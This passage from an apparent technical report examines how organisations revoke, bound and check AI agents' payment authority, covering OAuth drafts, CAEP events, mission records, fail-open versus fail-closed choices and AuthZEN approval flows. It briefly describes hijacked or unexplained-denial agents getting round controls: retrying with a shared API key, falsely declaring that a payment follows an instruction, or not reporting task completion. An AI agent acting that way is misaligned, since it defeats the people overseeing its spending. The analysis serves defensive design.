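2. The manager ends the agent's session at the identity provider.
3. The identity provider signs a session-revoked event and sends it to the bank.
4. The bank verifies the event, finds the tokens it affects and refuses them from then on.

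If the event takes five seconds to arrive and the bank acts on it immediately, at most one more payment gets through, even with a 60-minute token. The bank does no extra work for the other payments. But it must build and maintain the connection, match the identity provider's name for a user or agent to its own tokens, and keep a record of what it has blocked until those tokens expire.

Delivery is asynchronous, so the identity provider can finish its part before the bank has finished or even started. The manager's screen could show the session as ended while payments continue. According to the OpenID Foundation's *OpenID CAEP 1.0*, receivers can use the events to reduce access for "human or robotic users". The event only notifies the bank, which then has to refuse the agent's requests itself. If an event never arrives, the bank will keep accepting those requests, so it should still use short-lived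 tokens as a backstop.

The format also fits people better than agents. The OpenID Foundation's *WG Meeting* (2026), a working group's notes from February, lists a conference audience's question about how to sign out a whole organization when each event focuses on one user identifier. A company with several agents working for Alice has a similar, smaller problem. An event about Alice might stop all of them, and an event can stop just one only if the bank has a separate identifier for that agent.

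Interoperability is promising but at an early stage. The OpenID Foundation's *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP* describes an October 2025 test as the first against the final specifications. Eight organizations took part, five in person and three remotely. Such a test can show that different vendors' products exchange events correctly, but not how quickly a bank would stop an agent under normal load.

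The profile that should make products consistent is behind schedule. *OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale and Deshpande, 2024) includes two use cases, revoked sessions and changed credentials. DeCock expected a vote by 10 October, but it depended on a review that reached no conclusion. According to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026), the feedback showed the text needed several changes. On 15 September the working group agreed to make them and then start again with a 15-day working group review and a 60-day public review. A bank can build on SSF and CAEP now, but it can't yet require suppliers to meet a final version of the profile.

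### Revoking a whole chain

Suppose the payments agent had given 100 of the invoices to a helper, which got its own token through Token Exchange. If the manager revokes only the payments agent's token, the helper keeps paying, because revocation "does not cascade by specification", as Zagidulin and Caballero put it. The authorization server's logs may show which tokens came from which, but no rule requires the server to use those logs when it revokes a token.

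With zCaps, the resource already receives the whole chain, so it can refuse a request if any capability in the chain has been revoked. Whoever revokes a zCap posts the revocation to the resource server, which checks its own records each time the capability is used. Because the server doesn't rely on a cached copy, the delay before a revocation takes effect can be very short. The drawback is that the person revoking has to reach each resource. If the agents hold zCaps for a bank and a procurement service, the manager's software has to notify both.

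UCAN, the other capability format, also relies on a store of revocations at the service that carries out the action. But each operator chooses how revocations get there, for example by having servers pass them to one another. A revoked credential keeps working at a service until the revocation reaches it.

KYA-OS keeps each capability's revocation record with its issuer. The service downloads the status list from each hop's issuer and checks the lists in order from the start of the chain. A revocation near the start cuts off everyone further along, so the manager needs to update only one list. But the service must be able to reach every issuer. If each list is available 99.9% of the time and failures are independent, all five lists in a five-hop chain will be available only about 99.5% of the time. About one of Alice's 200 payments would then fail because of an outage.

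Zagidulin and Caballero also evaluate dSD-JWT, an early design for delegating signed credentials. Its status list covers only the credential at the start of the chain, so a company can cancel the whole chain, but to remove one helper it has to wait for that helper's credential to expire. AAuth avoids the downloads by keeping authority on its servers, and revoking a parent's grant there also affects its sub-agents. How soon the revocation reaches a resource depends on when that resource next interacts with those servers.

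### How one draft scaled back its cascade rule

*Delegated Agent Authorization Protocol (DAAP)* (Kumar, 2026), version 01 of the individual draft `draft-mishra-oauth-agent-grants`, contained the most ambitious OAuth-style rule. It required that revoking a grant also revoke every grant derived from it, at any depth, in a single all-or-nothing operation. Six months later, version 02, *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026), replaced most of the design.

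| Subject | Version 01, March 2026 | Version 02, 30 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking derived grants | Mandatory and all at once | Recommended, with the method left to each server |
| Checking a token's status | A dedicated endpoint, recommended for every use of a payment token | Required only if the deployment's risk model calls for it |
| Age of cached revocation data | No more than 300 seconds | No limit given |
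| Lifetime of a payment token | Recommended maximum of one hour | No figure given |
| Spending budgets | Optional, with a running balance at the server | Left to other specifications |
| Binding tokens to a key | No such rule for grant tokens | Required for access and refresh tokens |

Kumar said the aim was to narrow the document to a profile of existing OAuth mechanisms, with no new endpoints or token fields. That should make it easier to implement on companies' existing servers. But two authorization servers could both follow version 02 even though only one of them stops the helper when the manager revokes the payments agent.

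The guarantee in version 01 was weaker than it appears. The all-or-nothing operation took place in the authorization server's database, so a service with cached revocation data could accept a derived token for another five minutes, long enough for 15 payments. The draft also allowed clocks to differ by up to 300 seconds. A service that applied the whole allowance would accept a 5-minute token expiring at minute 15 until minute 20, and 24 payments would pass instead of nine. The cascade also didn't reach across organizations, because the server had to reject any sub-agent that didn't belong to the same developer.

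One rule in version 01 would have stopped Alice's run without any revocation. Services were supposed to verify a payment token online each time the agent used it, but the server had to report the token as invalid if anyone presented it for verification a second time. Alice's agent would have needed a new token for every payment. Version 02 drops this rule.

Version 02 also deals with accidental revocation. An agent must get a new refresh token every time it uses the old one. If the network loses the server's reply, the agent tries again with a token the server has already retired, which looks like theft and can lead the server to cancel every related token. With 5-minute tokens, this could happen at any of the 13 refreshes in Alice's run. Kumar would let servers resend the lost reply for a short period, preferably no more than 300 seconds, but only to the same client making exactly the same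 request, because otherwise a thief could use the grace period too.

### When a payment and a revocation cross

Even a bank that checks the token before every payment can pay after the manager has revoked it:

1. The payment service queries the authorization server, which replies that the token is active.
2. A tenth of a second later, the authorization server processes the manager's revocation.
3. A tenth of a second after that, the payment service makes the payment on the strength of the earlier reply.

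The authorization server gave a correct answer, but it was out of date by the time the payment service used it, even though neither server made an error. A faster network makes this rarer but can't rule it out, because messages always take time to arrive. Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledge a related delay, in which some servers have received notice of a revocation and others haven't, and ask implementers to keep it short.

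A bank can remove the ambiguity inside its own systems by keeping token status and payments in one database. It can then check the token and record the payment as a single operation, so every payment is either recorded before the revocation or fails. But the manager still can't stop a payment recorded before the revocation, and the method doesn't work if the company's identity provider holds the token status and the bank makes the payment.

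For payments that are hard to reverse, it is better to delay their release. If the bank held each payment for two minutes before releasing it, the manager could still cancel the six most recent payments at minute 12. This requires a cancel command separate from the one that revokes a token. The bank should also tell the manager which payments it accepted before the revocation took effect, because the manager can't work that out from the time of the revocation request.

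### When the bank can't check

In a network partition, two systems are both running but can't communicate. Zagidulin and Caballero found that every mechanism they surveyed requires a party to reach some system to post a revocation or learn of one, and that none defines what revocation means during a partition. This is a particular problem for capabilities, which can still be delegated and verified offline even though no revocation can get through until the connection returns.

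If the bank receives no revocations during a partition, it can't tell whether nobody has revoked anything or the manager's revocation can't get through. Regular "nothing has changed" messages would help, because the bank would notice when they stopped. It would still have to decide how long to rely on the last one, and it would need a rule for payments it had accepted in the meantime if it later learned that the manager had already revoked the agent's authority.

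The bank can either fail closed, which means refusing requests until it can check again, or fail open, which means continuing to accept them. The specifications differ on this:

- **Status lists** lean toward refusing. Looker and colleagues say a service should reject a token if any step of the status check fails.
- **KYA-OS** treats a list that the service can't reach as if the issuer had revoked the credential, and its highest conformance level requires a fresh reading.
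- **AAuth** leans toward continuing in the related case of signing keys. If a service can't download current keys, it should go on using its stored copies for up to 24 hours.
- **Kumar's version 02** leaves online status checks to each deployment's assessment of risk.

The status-list rule is less strict in practice than it sounds, because a list has two time limits. The bank should look for a newer copy after the first and stop relying on the old one after the second. If a download fails between the two, the bank can keep using the old copy, so the issuer sets the length of this grace period, perhaps without meaning to. In Looker and colleagues' sample list, the limits are 12 hours and 7,000 days, so a bank could keep using an old list for about 19 years without breaking the expiry rule.

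A simple calculation helps with the choice. Let p be the chance that someone has revoked the authority without the bank knowing, L the loss from making a payment that should have stopped, and D the cost of delaying a legitimate one. Refusing is cheaper on average when

p × L > (1 − p) × D

or, rearranged, when p is greater than D ÷ (L + D). If a wrongful payment would lose $10,000 and a delay would cost $5 in late fees, the threshold is about 1 in 2,000. The bank should then refuse unless it is very confident that nobody has revoked the agent's authority. The result can go the other way for an agent that adjusts the cooling in a refrigerated warehouse, where a refusal could spoil the stock within hours and a wrongful adjustment is easy to reverse.

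An attacker can also influence p. Someone with a stolen token could block the bank's connection to the status server to keep the token working, so an outage may be a sign of an attack. But if the bank fails closed, anyone who can take the status server offline can stop all the company's payments.

A bank can restrict the payments it accepts as its last successful check of the agent's authority gets older, rather than accepting or refusing them all. For example, it could accept payments as normal for 30 seconds after the check, then accept only those under $500 to existing suppliers, and refuse everything after 100 seconds. Even if the manager revoked the agent's authority just after the check, at most five payments would pass, which is the number Alice's company was prepared to tolerate.

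## Ending authority when the task ends or changes

A bank can follow every rule for checking tokens and still pay invoices after the payment run has been cancelled. Suppose that at 09:12, with 36 payments made and 164 to go, the finance director decides to hold the rest until next month, and Alice cancels the run. Nobody has stolen a credential and the agent is working properly. Its access token is valid, its refresh token will get it another, and every remaining payment is on the list and under $10,000. If the application Alice used doesn't pass the cancellation on to any other system, the agent can keep paying.

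Valid credentials can go on authorizing actions after the purpose that justified them has ended. Bucci calls this "ghost execution" in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, an editor's draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation. Refreshing a token overnight, for example, doesn't show that a job someone set up the previous morning still needs doing. Bucci wants standards to specify a task's lifetime separately from a credential's.

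Alice could have the tokens revoked, but OAuth has no object that represents her payment run. *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (McGuinness, 2026) explains why the existing objects don't fill this role. A scope describes access but not the task it serves. An access token lasts only minutes, and a refresh token is only a means of getting more of them. A consent record proves that Alice once agreed. If she uses the same agent under the same consent to pay staff expenses in the afternoon, revoking the refresh token to end the payment run also ends the expenses job.

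### A record of the task at the authorization server

McGuinness proposes a new object, the mission, which the authorization server keeps for as long as the task lasts. For Alice's run it would work like this:

1. The agent sends the bank's authorization server a description of the task, over a direct connection instead of through Alice's browser.
2. The server works out what access the task needs, within the limits of the description and its own policy.
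3. Alice reviews that access and approves it. The server stores the mission with two hashes, short fingerprints that would reveal any later change to the task or the access, and marks the mission as active.
4. When the agent requests a token, the server checks that the mission is still active. The token contains the permitted access, the mission's identifier and the hash of what Alice approved.
5. The server repeats the check at every refresh and every token exchange for a helper.
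6. When Alice cancels, the server marks the mission as revoked and refuses all further tokens for it.

The description in step 1 could look like this:

```json
{
  "goal": "Pay the 200 supplier invoices in batch 11.",
  "resources": ["https://payments.bank.example"],
  "constraints": ["Pay no more than $10,000 per invoice."],
  "success_criteria": ["The bank has accepted all 200 payments."],
  "expires_at": "2026-11-02T12:00:00Z",
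  "controls": { "max_derivations": 214 }
}
```

The last line caps how many times the server may issue tokens. If each token lasts five minutes, the payments agent needs 14, and the checking agent needs 200 if it gets a new one for each invoice. The cap doesn't limit payments, because an agent can make any number of them with one token. McGuinness leaves total budgets to an experimental companion document.

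Alice can cancel the mission without holding any of its tokens. The server must let Alice, the mission's approver or an administrator revoke it by its identifier. This improves on OAuth's standard revocation request, which only the client can send. But McGuinness doesn't define the format of the revocation command, so a company that pays through five banks might need five different procedures.

Revoking the mission doesn't cancel tokens the server has already issued. If the agent's current five-minute token was issued at 09:10, up to nine of the 164 payments could still go through. A bank that checks the token with the server before each payment would stop the payments sooner, because the server reports a token as inactive once its mission has ended. The introspection standard discourages explaining why a token is inactive, but McGuinness has the server give the mission's state as the reason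 so that a service can tell a finished task from a faulty token.

### Missions in AAuth

AAuth keeps the record at the person server, which represents Alice, rather than at the bank. Hardt makes missions optional. An agent proposes one by describing in ordinary language what it intends to do, and the person server arranges approval. When the agent later needs access to a resource, the person server gives the mission, its history and the agent's justification to a decision-maker, who may be a human or an AI model. According to Zagidulin and Caballero, the agent can also ask the person server whether it may take a particular action, and the server can record the answer in a mission log.

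In McGuinness's design, Alice approves a fixed set of permissions, and software checks later requests against it. In AAuth, a person or software judges each access request against the task. This could catch a request that is within limits but no longer makes sense, provided the finance director's decision has reached the person server.

Ending a mission works much the same way in both. In version 10 of AAuth, the person server denies token requests that refer to a revoked mission, but a resource verifies a token without contacting its issuer. Tokens already issued therefore keep working until they expire, unless the resource receives a revocation request. Zagidulin and Caballero found no fixed lifetime for these tokens. An example token in the draft lasts an hour, long enough to cover most of Alice's remaining payments.

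### Pausing, finishing or changing the task

McGuinness originally proposed five states for a mission: active, suspended, completed, revoked and expired. The July 2026 draft requires only active, revoked and expired. An optional companion, *Mission Status*, covers suspending, resuming and completing a mission. A server can therefore conform to the main draft without being able to record that a mission is complete.

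If the agent pays the last invoice at 10:07 and the mission expires at noon, the agent can still get tokens for 113 minutes with no work left to do. An earlier expiry would shorten this period but could cut off a run that started late. Alice's success criterion doesn't help, because it is there for Alice and auditors to read, and McGuinness forbids the server to use it to control access. Someone has to tell the server that the job is done. The agent is the obvious candidate, but a hijacked agent would have a strong reason not to report this, since it could keep getting tokens until the mission expires.

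AAuth defines completion, but Hardt leaves most other administration of a mission's state, including what happens to that state on revocation, to a companion specification. An earlier draft, Hardt (2026), *AAuth Mission*, was meant to cover the mission lifecycle and an administrative interface. For now, neither main specification defines how to pause Alice's run at 09:12 and resume it next month. McGuinness makes pausing safe to add later, because software must treat any state other than "active", including one it doesn't recognize, as not permitting further tokens.

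Alice might also want to change the job rather than end it. McGuinness's mission record can't change after approval, so raising the limit to $12,500 requires a new approval and a successor mission. If Alice wants to exclude a disputed supplier, the agent can request narrower tokens, but it isn't required to. To make the exclusion binding, she would have to revoke the mission and approve a replacement.

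If Alice leaves the company at 09:12, the invoices are still due. McGuinness records the person the agent acts for separately from the person who approved the mission, so an administrator could have approved this mission. But neither name can be changed, and nobody can transfer the mission to Alice's successor. The company must either start a new mission or let the run finish in Alice's name after she has left.

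Another limitation is that each record belongs to one server. Alice's agents also use a procurement service with its own authorization server, so the checker might keep reading purchase orders after the bank has stopped the payments. One of McGuinness's companion drafts lets a mission extend into one other organization's systems, but longer chains are future work. In *Why a Mission Authority Server*, McGuinness acknowledges that neither OAuth nor AAuth provides a single authoritative mission across several authorization servers, and proposes moving the record to a separate server.

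### Is anyone still able to stop the agent?

A mission record can show that someone has ended a task. Bucci argues that a service also needs to know whether the principal is still able to end it. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Knowing who is acting doesn't establish whether they should still be acting.
2. A permission that no one checks when the action happens is only advice.
3. Authority depends on the current state of the principal and the agent, on the scope, and on the conditions under which the principal granted it.
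4. Any of these can change after the grant. A person who loses authority halfway through a job stops, but an agent continues until something stops it.
5. The authority a server checked when it issued the token may therefore differ from the authority that exists when the agent acts. The service must evaluate it at the moment of action.
6. Some changes leave the principal unable to revoke anything and produce no event that would prompt someone else to do so. The evaluation must therefore include whether the principal can still authorize, redirect or revoke.

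The first four steps are hard to dispute, but the fifth goes further than they justify. They show that a service needs recent information, not that it needs a new check for every action. Bucci accepts that a request and a revocation can always cross in transit, so even a check at the moment of action relies on slightly old information. The more original part of Bucci's argument is that token checks should cover the task and the person as well as the credential, which they ordinarily cover.

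Bucci documents a case in which an agent and a human wrote an IETF draft together and submitted it through an open GitHub route. The records showed a valid contributor, and no check compared the submission with what the working group wanted. The group had never authorized the submission, so the case does little to support the point about time, which concerns authority that is valid at first and later lapses.

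For the sixth step, Bucci introduces "subject agency state", a measure of how far the principal can currently take part in controlling the agent. It has five values:

| State | Bucci's rule | In Alice's case |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Current instructions govern, and the agent accepts new ones | Alice is at her desk and can cancel |
| Temporarily unavailable | Earlier instructions stand, within limits set in advance | Alice is on a short flight, and the run continues |
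| Impaired | Only actions approved in advance for this state; new instructions wait | Alice is sedated in hospital and tries to raise the limit |
| Unresponsive | Authority passes to someone designated in advance | Nobody can reach Alice, and her manager takes over |
| Permanently incapacitated | The designated person acts under a legal instrument, guided by the principal's earlier wishes | The company appoints a replacement for work tasks; a personal agent would follow her power of attorney |

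The model draws on the law of legal capacity and on research into supported decision-making. Bucci defends its relevance by noting that more than 55 million people in the United States are over 65. That is a good reason to plan for a person's incapacity when an agent manages their household for years. Such planning matters much less for a 67-minute payment run, especially since the company owes the money and other employees can stop the agent.

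The rule for impairment is also risky because, taken literally, it would make the agent set aside a stop instruction from anyone the system had classified as impaired. If the classification were wrong, Alice could no longer control her own agent. It would be safer to let her stop or narrow the run whatever her state, and to hold only instructions that expand it.

Someone also has to decide which state Alice is in. Bucci would infer it from her presence, her responsiveness and departures from her usual behavior, but leaves open who has the authority to decide. Bucci cites working implementations that do this in real time, including a demonstration in April 2026, but a demonstration doesn't establish that software can tell an impaired person from a busy one.

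### The costs of checking every action

Zagidulin and Caballero object to designs that require a policy decision for every request. The burden is small for Alice's 200 payments but not for the agent that reads 50 customer records a second. If the service refuses requests whenever the check is unavailable, which Bucci recommends as the default, and the check is available 99.9% of the time, about 180 of that agent's legitimate reads will fail every hour.

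Bucci allows exceptions where refusing would do more harm than continuing, and wants stricter checks for actions with greater consequences. McGuinness's *What Runtime Enforcement Adds* similarly describes an optional second layer that checks consequential actions against the mission when the agent requests them. A deployment with only the first layer controls which tokens the agent can get but doesn't check its individual actions against the mission. Alice's company could sensibly check every payment against the mission and rely on short-lived tokens for reading invoices.

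Privacy is harder to fix. AAuth keeps the delegation history on a server that "sees everything", according to Zagidulin and Caballero, who also think the design concentrates complexity and risk there. If the server also tracked Alice's capacity, it would hold sensitive information about her health and habits alongside a record of her agents' work. In McGuinness's design, tokens for different services carry the same mission identifier, so the services can link their records of one task. McGuinness chose this deliberately because auditors need the link too.

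The most serious objection is that software can't easily test whether an action still serves a purpose. In McGuinness's design, the goal is ordinary text of up to 4,096 characters, and two authorization servers may derive different access from the same description. If a server uses an AI model for this step, it may not get the same result twice. McGuinness therefore recommends that the agent propose specific access for the server to narrow. For open-ended tasks, the server can set limits that apply whatever the agent finds, such as access to only one customer's records or a maximum amount.

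Schrock (2026), in *EP Bounded Execution*, agrees that approving every action separately can be impractical, but argues that treating a goal as authority removes the boundary the check is supposed to enforce. Schrock instead proposes a signed graph that lists every permitted action, what each one depends on and how many attempts the agent gets. Alice could list her 200 payments this way because she knows them all in advance, but she couldn't list every action needed for an instruction like "sort out this customer's complaint".

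Even an exact list doesn't solve the problem at 09:12, when payment 90 is still on the list, under the limit and within the permitted hours, although the finance director no longer wants it made. Software can check whether someone has marked the mission as ended, but it can't detect the director's decision unless someone records it. For a task like Alice's, a reliable way to tell the software about that decision is more useful than a better description of the goal.

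### Cleaning up after 36 payments

Besides leaving the 36 payments in place, revoking the mission can leave other work half-finished. Suppose the agent reserved money for the whole batch at 09:00, and marks each invoice as paid in the company's accounts once the bank confirms the payment. When Alice cancels, the work might stand like this:

| Work at 09:12 | What should happen | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
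| Invoices 1 to 35: paid and marked as paid | Nothing, unless a payment was wrong | None |
| Invoice 36: paid but not yet marked | Complete the record | Edit the accounts |
| Invoice 37: payment request sent, no reply yet | Find out whether the bank accepted it | Read payment status |
| Invoice 38: the checker is reading the purchase order | Abandon the check | None |
| Invoices 39 to 200: not started | Leave them for next month | None for now |
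| Up to $1.64 million reserved for unpaid invoices | Release it | Change the reservation |

An agent can safely abandon work that has changed nothing outside the agent, such as the check on invoice 38. It should complete a step if stopping halfway would leave another system with a false record, and reverse a step that ties up money or goods. Recovering a wrong payment is harder, because the supplier may have to agree to return it.

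If next month's run starts from the original list and nobody has removed the paid invoices, the company could pay the first 36 suppliers twice, at a cost of up to $360,000. An Internet-Draft by Munoz describes a method that would help with invoice 37. It creates a signed record of each authorized request before the request goes out, then a second record tied to the request as sent. If an authorization had no matching second record, Alice would know which payment to investigate, although only the bank can confirm whether it accepted the payment.

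The payments agent can't do the clean-up under the revoked mission, because the authorization server won't issue it new tokens. A token it already holds might work for another three minutes, but that same gap lets nine unwanted payments through. Under McGuinness's rules, a companion document could add a "winding down" state, but this wouldn't help because only an active mission permits new tokens.

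McGuinness's lifecycle rules don't cover who may authorize the clean-up, and Hardt defers the administration part of AAuth, where an equivalent rule would belong. Bucci comes closest by having a designated person take over when the principal is unresponsive, but doesn't say which half-finished actions that person should complete or reverse. Under McGuinness's rules, the company can still create a second mission for the clean-up that allows reading payment status, correcting the accounts and releasing the reservation, but not making payments. A program other than the payments agent should carry it out, in case that agent was the reason for stopping. Alice's manager should also be able to approve it, because Alice may have left the company or be unreachable.

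## What a refusal should tell an agent

Invoice 120 in Alice's batch is for $14,500, and the company's gateway refuses the payments agent's attempt to pay it because the amount exceeds Alice's $10,000 limit. Her manager could approve the payment, and the refusal doesn't affect the remaining 80 invoices, so the agent should request approval and carry on with them. It can do this only if the gateway gives the reason for the refusal.

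### Six reasons for a refusal

| Reason | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Not authenticated | The agent's token has expired | Get a new token and try again |
| Never permitted | The company bars all payments to this supplier | Skip the invoice and report it |
| Not permitted with this token | The token allows reading payments but not making them | Request a token with the right scope |
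| Not yet permitted | The invoice is above Alice's limit, but her manager can approve it | Request approval and continue with the other invoices |
| No longer permitted | Alice has cancelled the run | Stop the whole run |
| Unable to decide | The policy decision point is down | Wait, then try again |

HTTP, the protocol that web services use, has two main codes for refusing access. Code 401 means the request lacked valid credentials, and 403 means the service understood the request but won't carry it out. OAuth adds a short error code to each. With a 401, `invalid_token` covers expired, revoked and malformed tokens alike. With a 403, `insufficient_scope` means the token doesn't grant the necessary access, and the service can list the scopes it requires.

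A standard error code is enough when a token has expired or lacks a scope. But a barred supplier, an invoice over the limit and a cancelled run can all produce the same 403 with no explanation. If Alice cancels a run by revoking the agent's token, the agent gets the same `invalid_token` error as for an expired token, so it will normally try its refresh token. If that fails too, it usually asks for consent again, and Alice gets a request to restart the run she has just cancelled.

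RFC 9470, OAuth's standard for step-up authentication, covers refusals that a new login can resolve. If the bank wants stronger or more recent proof that Alice is present, it returns an error stating what kind of login it requires or how recent the login must be. Alice signs in again and the agent gets a new token. A new login doesn't help with invoice 120, because it doesn't raise her limit. It also proves little about whether she approved a particular payment. Mohamad Khalil Yossif, who has written his own draft on the subject, pointed out to Rifaat Shekh-Yusef in May 2026 that a token issued after a step-up can authorize any number of later actions that the user never saw.

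A conventional program that gets an unexpected 403 usually logs an error and stops. An agent chooses its next step, and a refusal without an explanation gives it little information for that choice. It may retry the request. *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) argues that unexplained denials push agents into loops that waste computation and delay any other agent waiting for the result, but gives no figures. The agent may also try to get access another way. HTTP allows a client to repeat a 403 request with different credentials, which for this agent could mean the finance department's shared API key. Or it may abandon the batch and leave 80 suppliers unpaid because one invoice was refused.

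Nick Davis of the identity company Okta says that agents that reach a policy boundary today work around it "in increasingly complex ways". His remark appears in the OpenID Foundation's (2026) announcement of a standard that Okta supports, and he offers no data for the claim.

### How a gateway asks for a decision

In the Authorization API from the foundation's AuthZEN working group, the gateway sends the decision point a subject, an action and a resource, with an optional context. For invoice 120 it could send:

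```json
{
  "subject": {"type": "user", "id": "alice@company.example"},
  "action": {"name": "pay"},
  "resource": {
    "type": "invoice",
    "id": "inv-120",
    "properties": {"amount": 14500, "payee": "supplier-31"}
  }
}
```

The decision point replies with `decision` set to true or false and can add its own context. The request has only five mandatory fields: the subject's type and identifier, the action's name, and the resource's type and identifier. *AuthZEN Profile for OAuth 2.0 Token Issuance* (Gazitt, 2026) explains that requiring so few fields lets policy engines with very different designs read the same request.

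The amount isn't one of the five. Gazitt's profile, which covers the decision to issue a token, treats a payment amount as only advisory, so whether a decision point considers it depends on the deployment. Alice's company should check whether its own decision point does, because a product could conform to the API without reading the amount.

The reply has no third value for "unable to decide". When an authorization server can't get a decision on a token in time, Gazitt would let it defer the request instead of denying it. The server would give the client a code to use to collect the answer later. This helps an agent waiting for a token, but not one waiting to make a payment.

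### A denial that the agent can do something about

The basic reply for invoice 120 is `{"decision": false}`, the same as for a barred supplier. *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) adds a "requestable denial", a refusal that also includes where to ask for approval. The working group adopted the profile as a draft in May 2026. The messages below are adapted from the draft's examples, shortened and with Alice's details filled in.

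When the decision point refuses a request, the gateway can ask for approval only if the reply includes an `access_request` object. Otherwise, the gateway must treat the refusal as final, whatever else the reply contains.

```json
{
  "decision": false,
  "context": {
    "evaluation_id": "eval_120",
    "reason": "approval_required",
    "access_request": {
      "endpoint": "https://pdp.company.example/access/v1/requests",
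      "template": "manager_approval",
      "expires_at": "2026-11-02T09:50:00Z"
    }
  }
}
```

**2. The gateway submits an access request.** It posts the same subject, action and resource to that endpoint before 09:50, with a reason for the payment and the details of the denial:

```json
{
  "context": {"business_justification": "Annual maintenance, due today"},
  "denial": {
    "evaluation_id": "eval_120",
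    "expires_at": "2026-11-02T09:50:00Z",
    "reason": "approval_required"
  }
}
```

The service that receives the request uses `evaluation_id` to confirm that this denial happened and concerned this invoice. If the service can't look up the decision point's records, the decision point includes a signed token in the denial for the gateway to return unchanged. If the form requires information the gateway can't get, such as a cost center, the gateway must not invent it.

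**3. The service returns a task handle.** This is a reference to the pending request, with an address for checking its status:

```json
{
  "task": {
    "id": "arq_8C1V4",
    "status": "pending",
    "status_endpoint": "https://pdp.company.example/access/v1/requests/arq_8C1V4",
    "expires_at": "2026-11-02T12:00:00Z"
  }
}
```

The agent can now move on to invoice 121. The gateway checks the status at growing intervals of up to a minute, or has the service notify it. The handle still works after a restart, so if the agent finishes the other invoices at 10:07 and shuts down, another authorized copy can pick up the request later. Someone who steals the handle can't read the status with it alone, because the service checks each caller's authorization.

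A pending task ends as approved, denied, expired, cancelled or failed. A request that bundles several invoices can also end as "partial", which means the invoices had different results. The gateway must treat any status it doesn't recognize as not approved.

**4. The manager approves.** At 10:20 the status changes, and the response contains a record of the approval:

```json
{
  "task": {"id": "arq_8C1V4", "status": "approved"},
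  "result": {
    "mode": "reevaluate",
    "approval": {
      "id": "apr_K4JE6",
      "approved_at": "2026-11-02T10:20:00Z",
      "approved_until": "2026-11-02T11:20:00Z"
    }
  }
}
```

**5. The decision point decides again.** The gateway resends its original request with the approval attached as `context.approval`. The decision point checks that the approval is genuine, is still in force and applies to this caller and this payment, and then applies current policy. If it returns `"decision": true`, the gateway lets the payment through.

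The central rule is that a denial stays a denial. Only a new decision can permit the payment, not the offer in step 1 or the approval in step 4. If the company bars the supplier at 10:15, the manager's approval at 10:20 doesn't override the bar. The rule also makes the profile safe to introduce gradually, since an older gateway that ignores the extra object still reads `false` and refuses the payment.

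McGuinness contrasts this with a common informal arrangement where someone clicks "approve" in a chat channel and an administrator adds the agent to a list of exceptions. Nobody checks that approval again when the agent acts, and the exception often stays in place. He also says that CIBA, the protocol for sending an approval prompt to a phone, isn't a substitute, because a successful CIBA exchange ends with a new token. The payments agent already has a valid one and lacks only the manager's decision.

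McGuinness requires approvals to expire but doesn't require them to be single-use. Until 11:20, the decision point could approve the same $14,500 payment twice, so the company still needs its own check for duplicate payments.

The second decision can also be a refusal, and here the profile gives a more precise explanation than it does in step 1:

| Reason code | Meaning | Suggested next step |
|---|---|---|
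| `approval_expired` | The approval ran out, or someone revoked, cancelled or replaced it | Request approval again |
| `out_of_scope` | The approval is valid but doesn't cover this action | Request approval again |
| `grant_pending` | The approval is valid, but another system hasn't applied it yet | Retry |
| `policy_denied` | Current policy forbids the action despite the approval | None |
| `approval_unverifiable` | The decision point can't verify the approval | None |

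All these messages go to the gateway, and the agent may see very little of them. McGuinness advises gateways not to pass the status address or the approval record to callers that aren't enforcement points. The gateway can instead give the agent a readable description and a link to the request, or a status address of its own. The profile doesn't define an interface for agents, so two gateways could describe the same pending request differently. In McGuinness's agent example, the agent's runtime is the enforcement point and receives everything. That arrangement is poor for payments unless the bank also checks them, because an attacker who controlled the runtime could skip the decision.

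### Working out what a tool call means

When an agent calls a tool such as `create_payment` through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the call must be translated into a subject, action and resource before a decision point can evaluate it. *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026), known as COAZ ("Compatible with OpenID AuthZEN"), defines that translation. The AuthZEN group has also adopted the profile as a working-group draft.

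The tool's author writes the mapping, and the agent's software receives it with the list of available tools. In the simplified form that a speaker at the MCP Dev Summit (2026) presented, a mapping for Alice's payments could look like this:

```json
"x-authzen-mapping": {
  "subject": "$user",
  "action": "pay",
  "resource": {"type": "invoice", "id": "$params.arguments.invoice_id"},
  "context": {"agent": "$agent", "amount": "$params.arguments.amount"}
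}
```

When the agent calls the tool, the gateway fills in the values and asks for a decision before the tool runs. Olivier's company, Cerbos, writes in its blog post *MCP authorization standards* that a denial comes back as a protocol error and the tool can't run, so the agent's software can't treat the denial as a warning. The OpenID Foundation has since released the MCP part as a separate draft, according to its *Getting Cozy with COAZ*.

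The design depends on each tool's author. If the mapping for `create_payment` omits the amount, the decision point can't apply Alice's limit, however good the company's policy is. In the working-group thread *Updated COAZ proposal*, critics objected that COAZ has no standard names for actions and resource types, and that it adds overhead. Another message in the thread raises the question of whether the policy should control Alice's access to the tool or to the resource behind it. A standard question about the tool would be easier to share between products, but for invoice 120 only a question about the payment itself is useful, because Alice is allowed to use the payment tool.

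### A rival design that explains more

Sato's individual draft, last revised in May 2026, gives the agent much more information and demands more from it in return. Before each action, the agent has to declare its goal, the basis for its choice and its confidence. An enforcement component records this declaration and then evaluates the policy. If the policy denies the action, the agent receives:

- a code for the type of refusal and a readable reason
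- a list of actions it may take now, and optionally a sequence of steps that would make the denied action possible
- the number of times it has already been denied this action in the session
- whether it can ask for a human decision

In Sato's payment example, the policy denies a payment above the agent's threshold. The agent tries again, explains what has changed and requests a human decision. A person approves, and the agent submits the payment a third time, now describing it as an instruction.

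A hijacked payments agent could exploit that last step. One of Sato's sample policies permits a payment if the agent declares that it is following an instruction. The agent is supposed to identify where the instruction came from, but Sato's validation steps don't check this, so a hijacked agent could declare that any payment follows an instruction and satisfy the policy. Sato acknowledges that a declaration doesn't prove what the agent intends. It is useful as evidence for a later investigation, but it shouldn't be the condition for releasing money.

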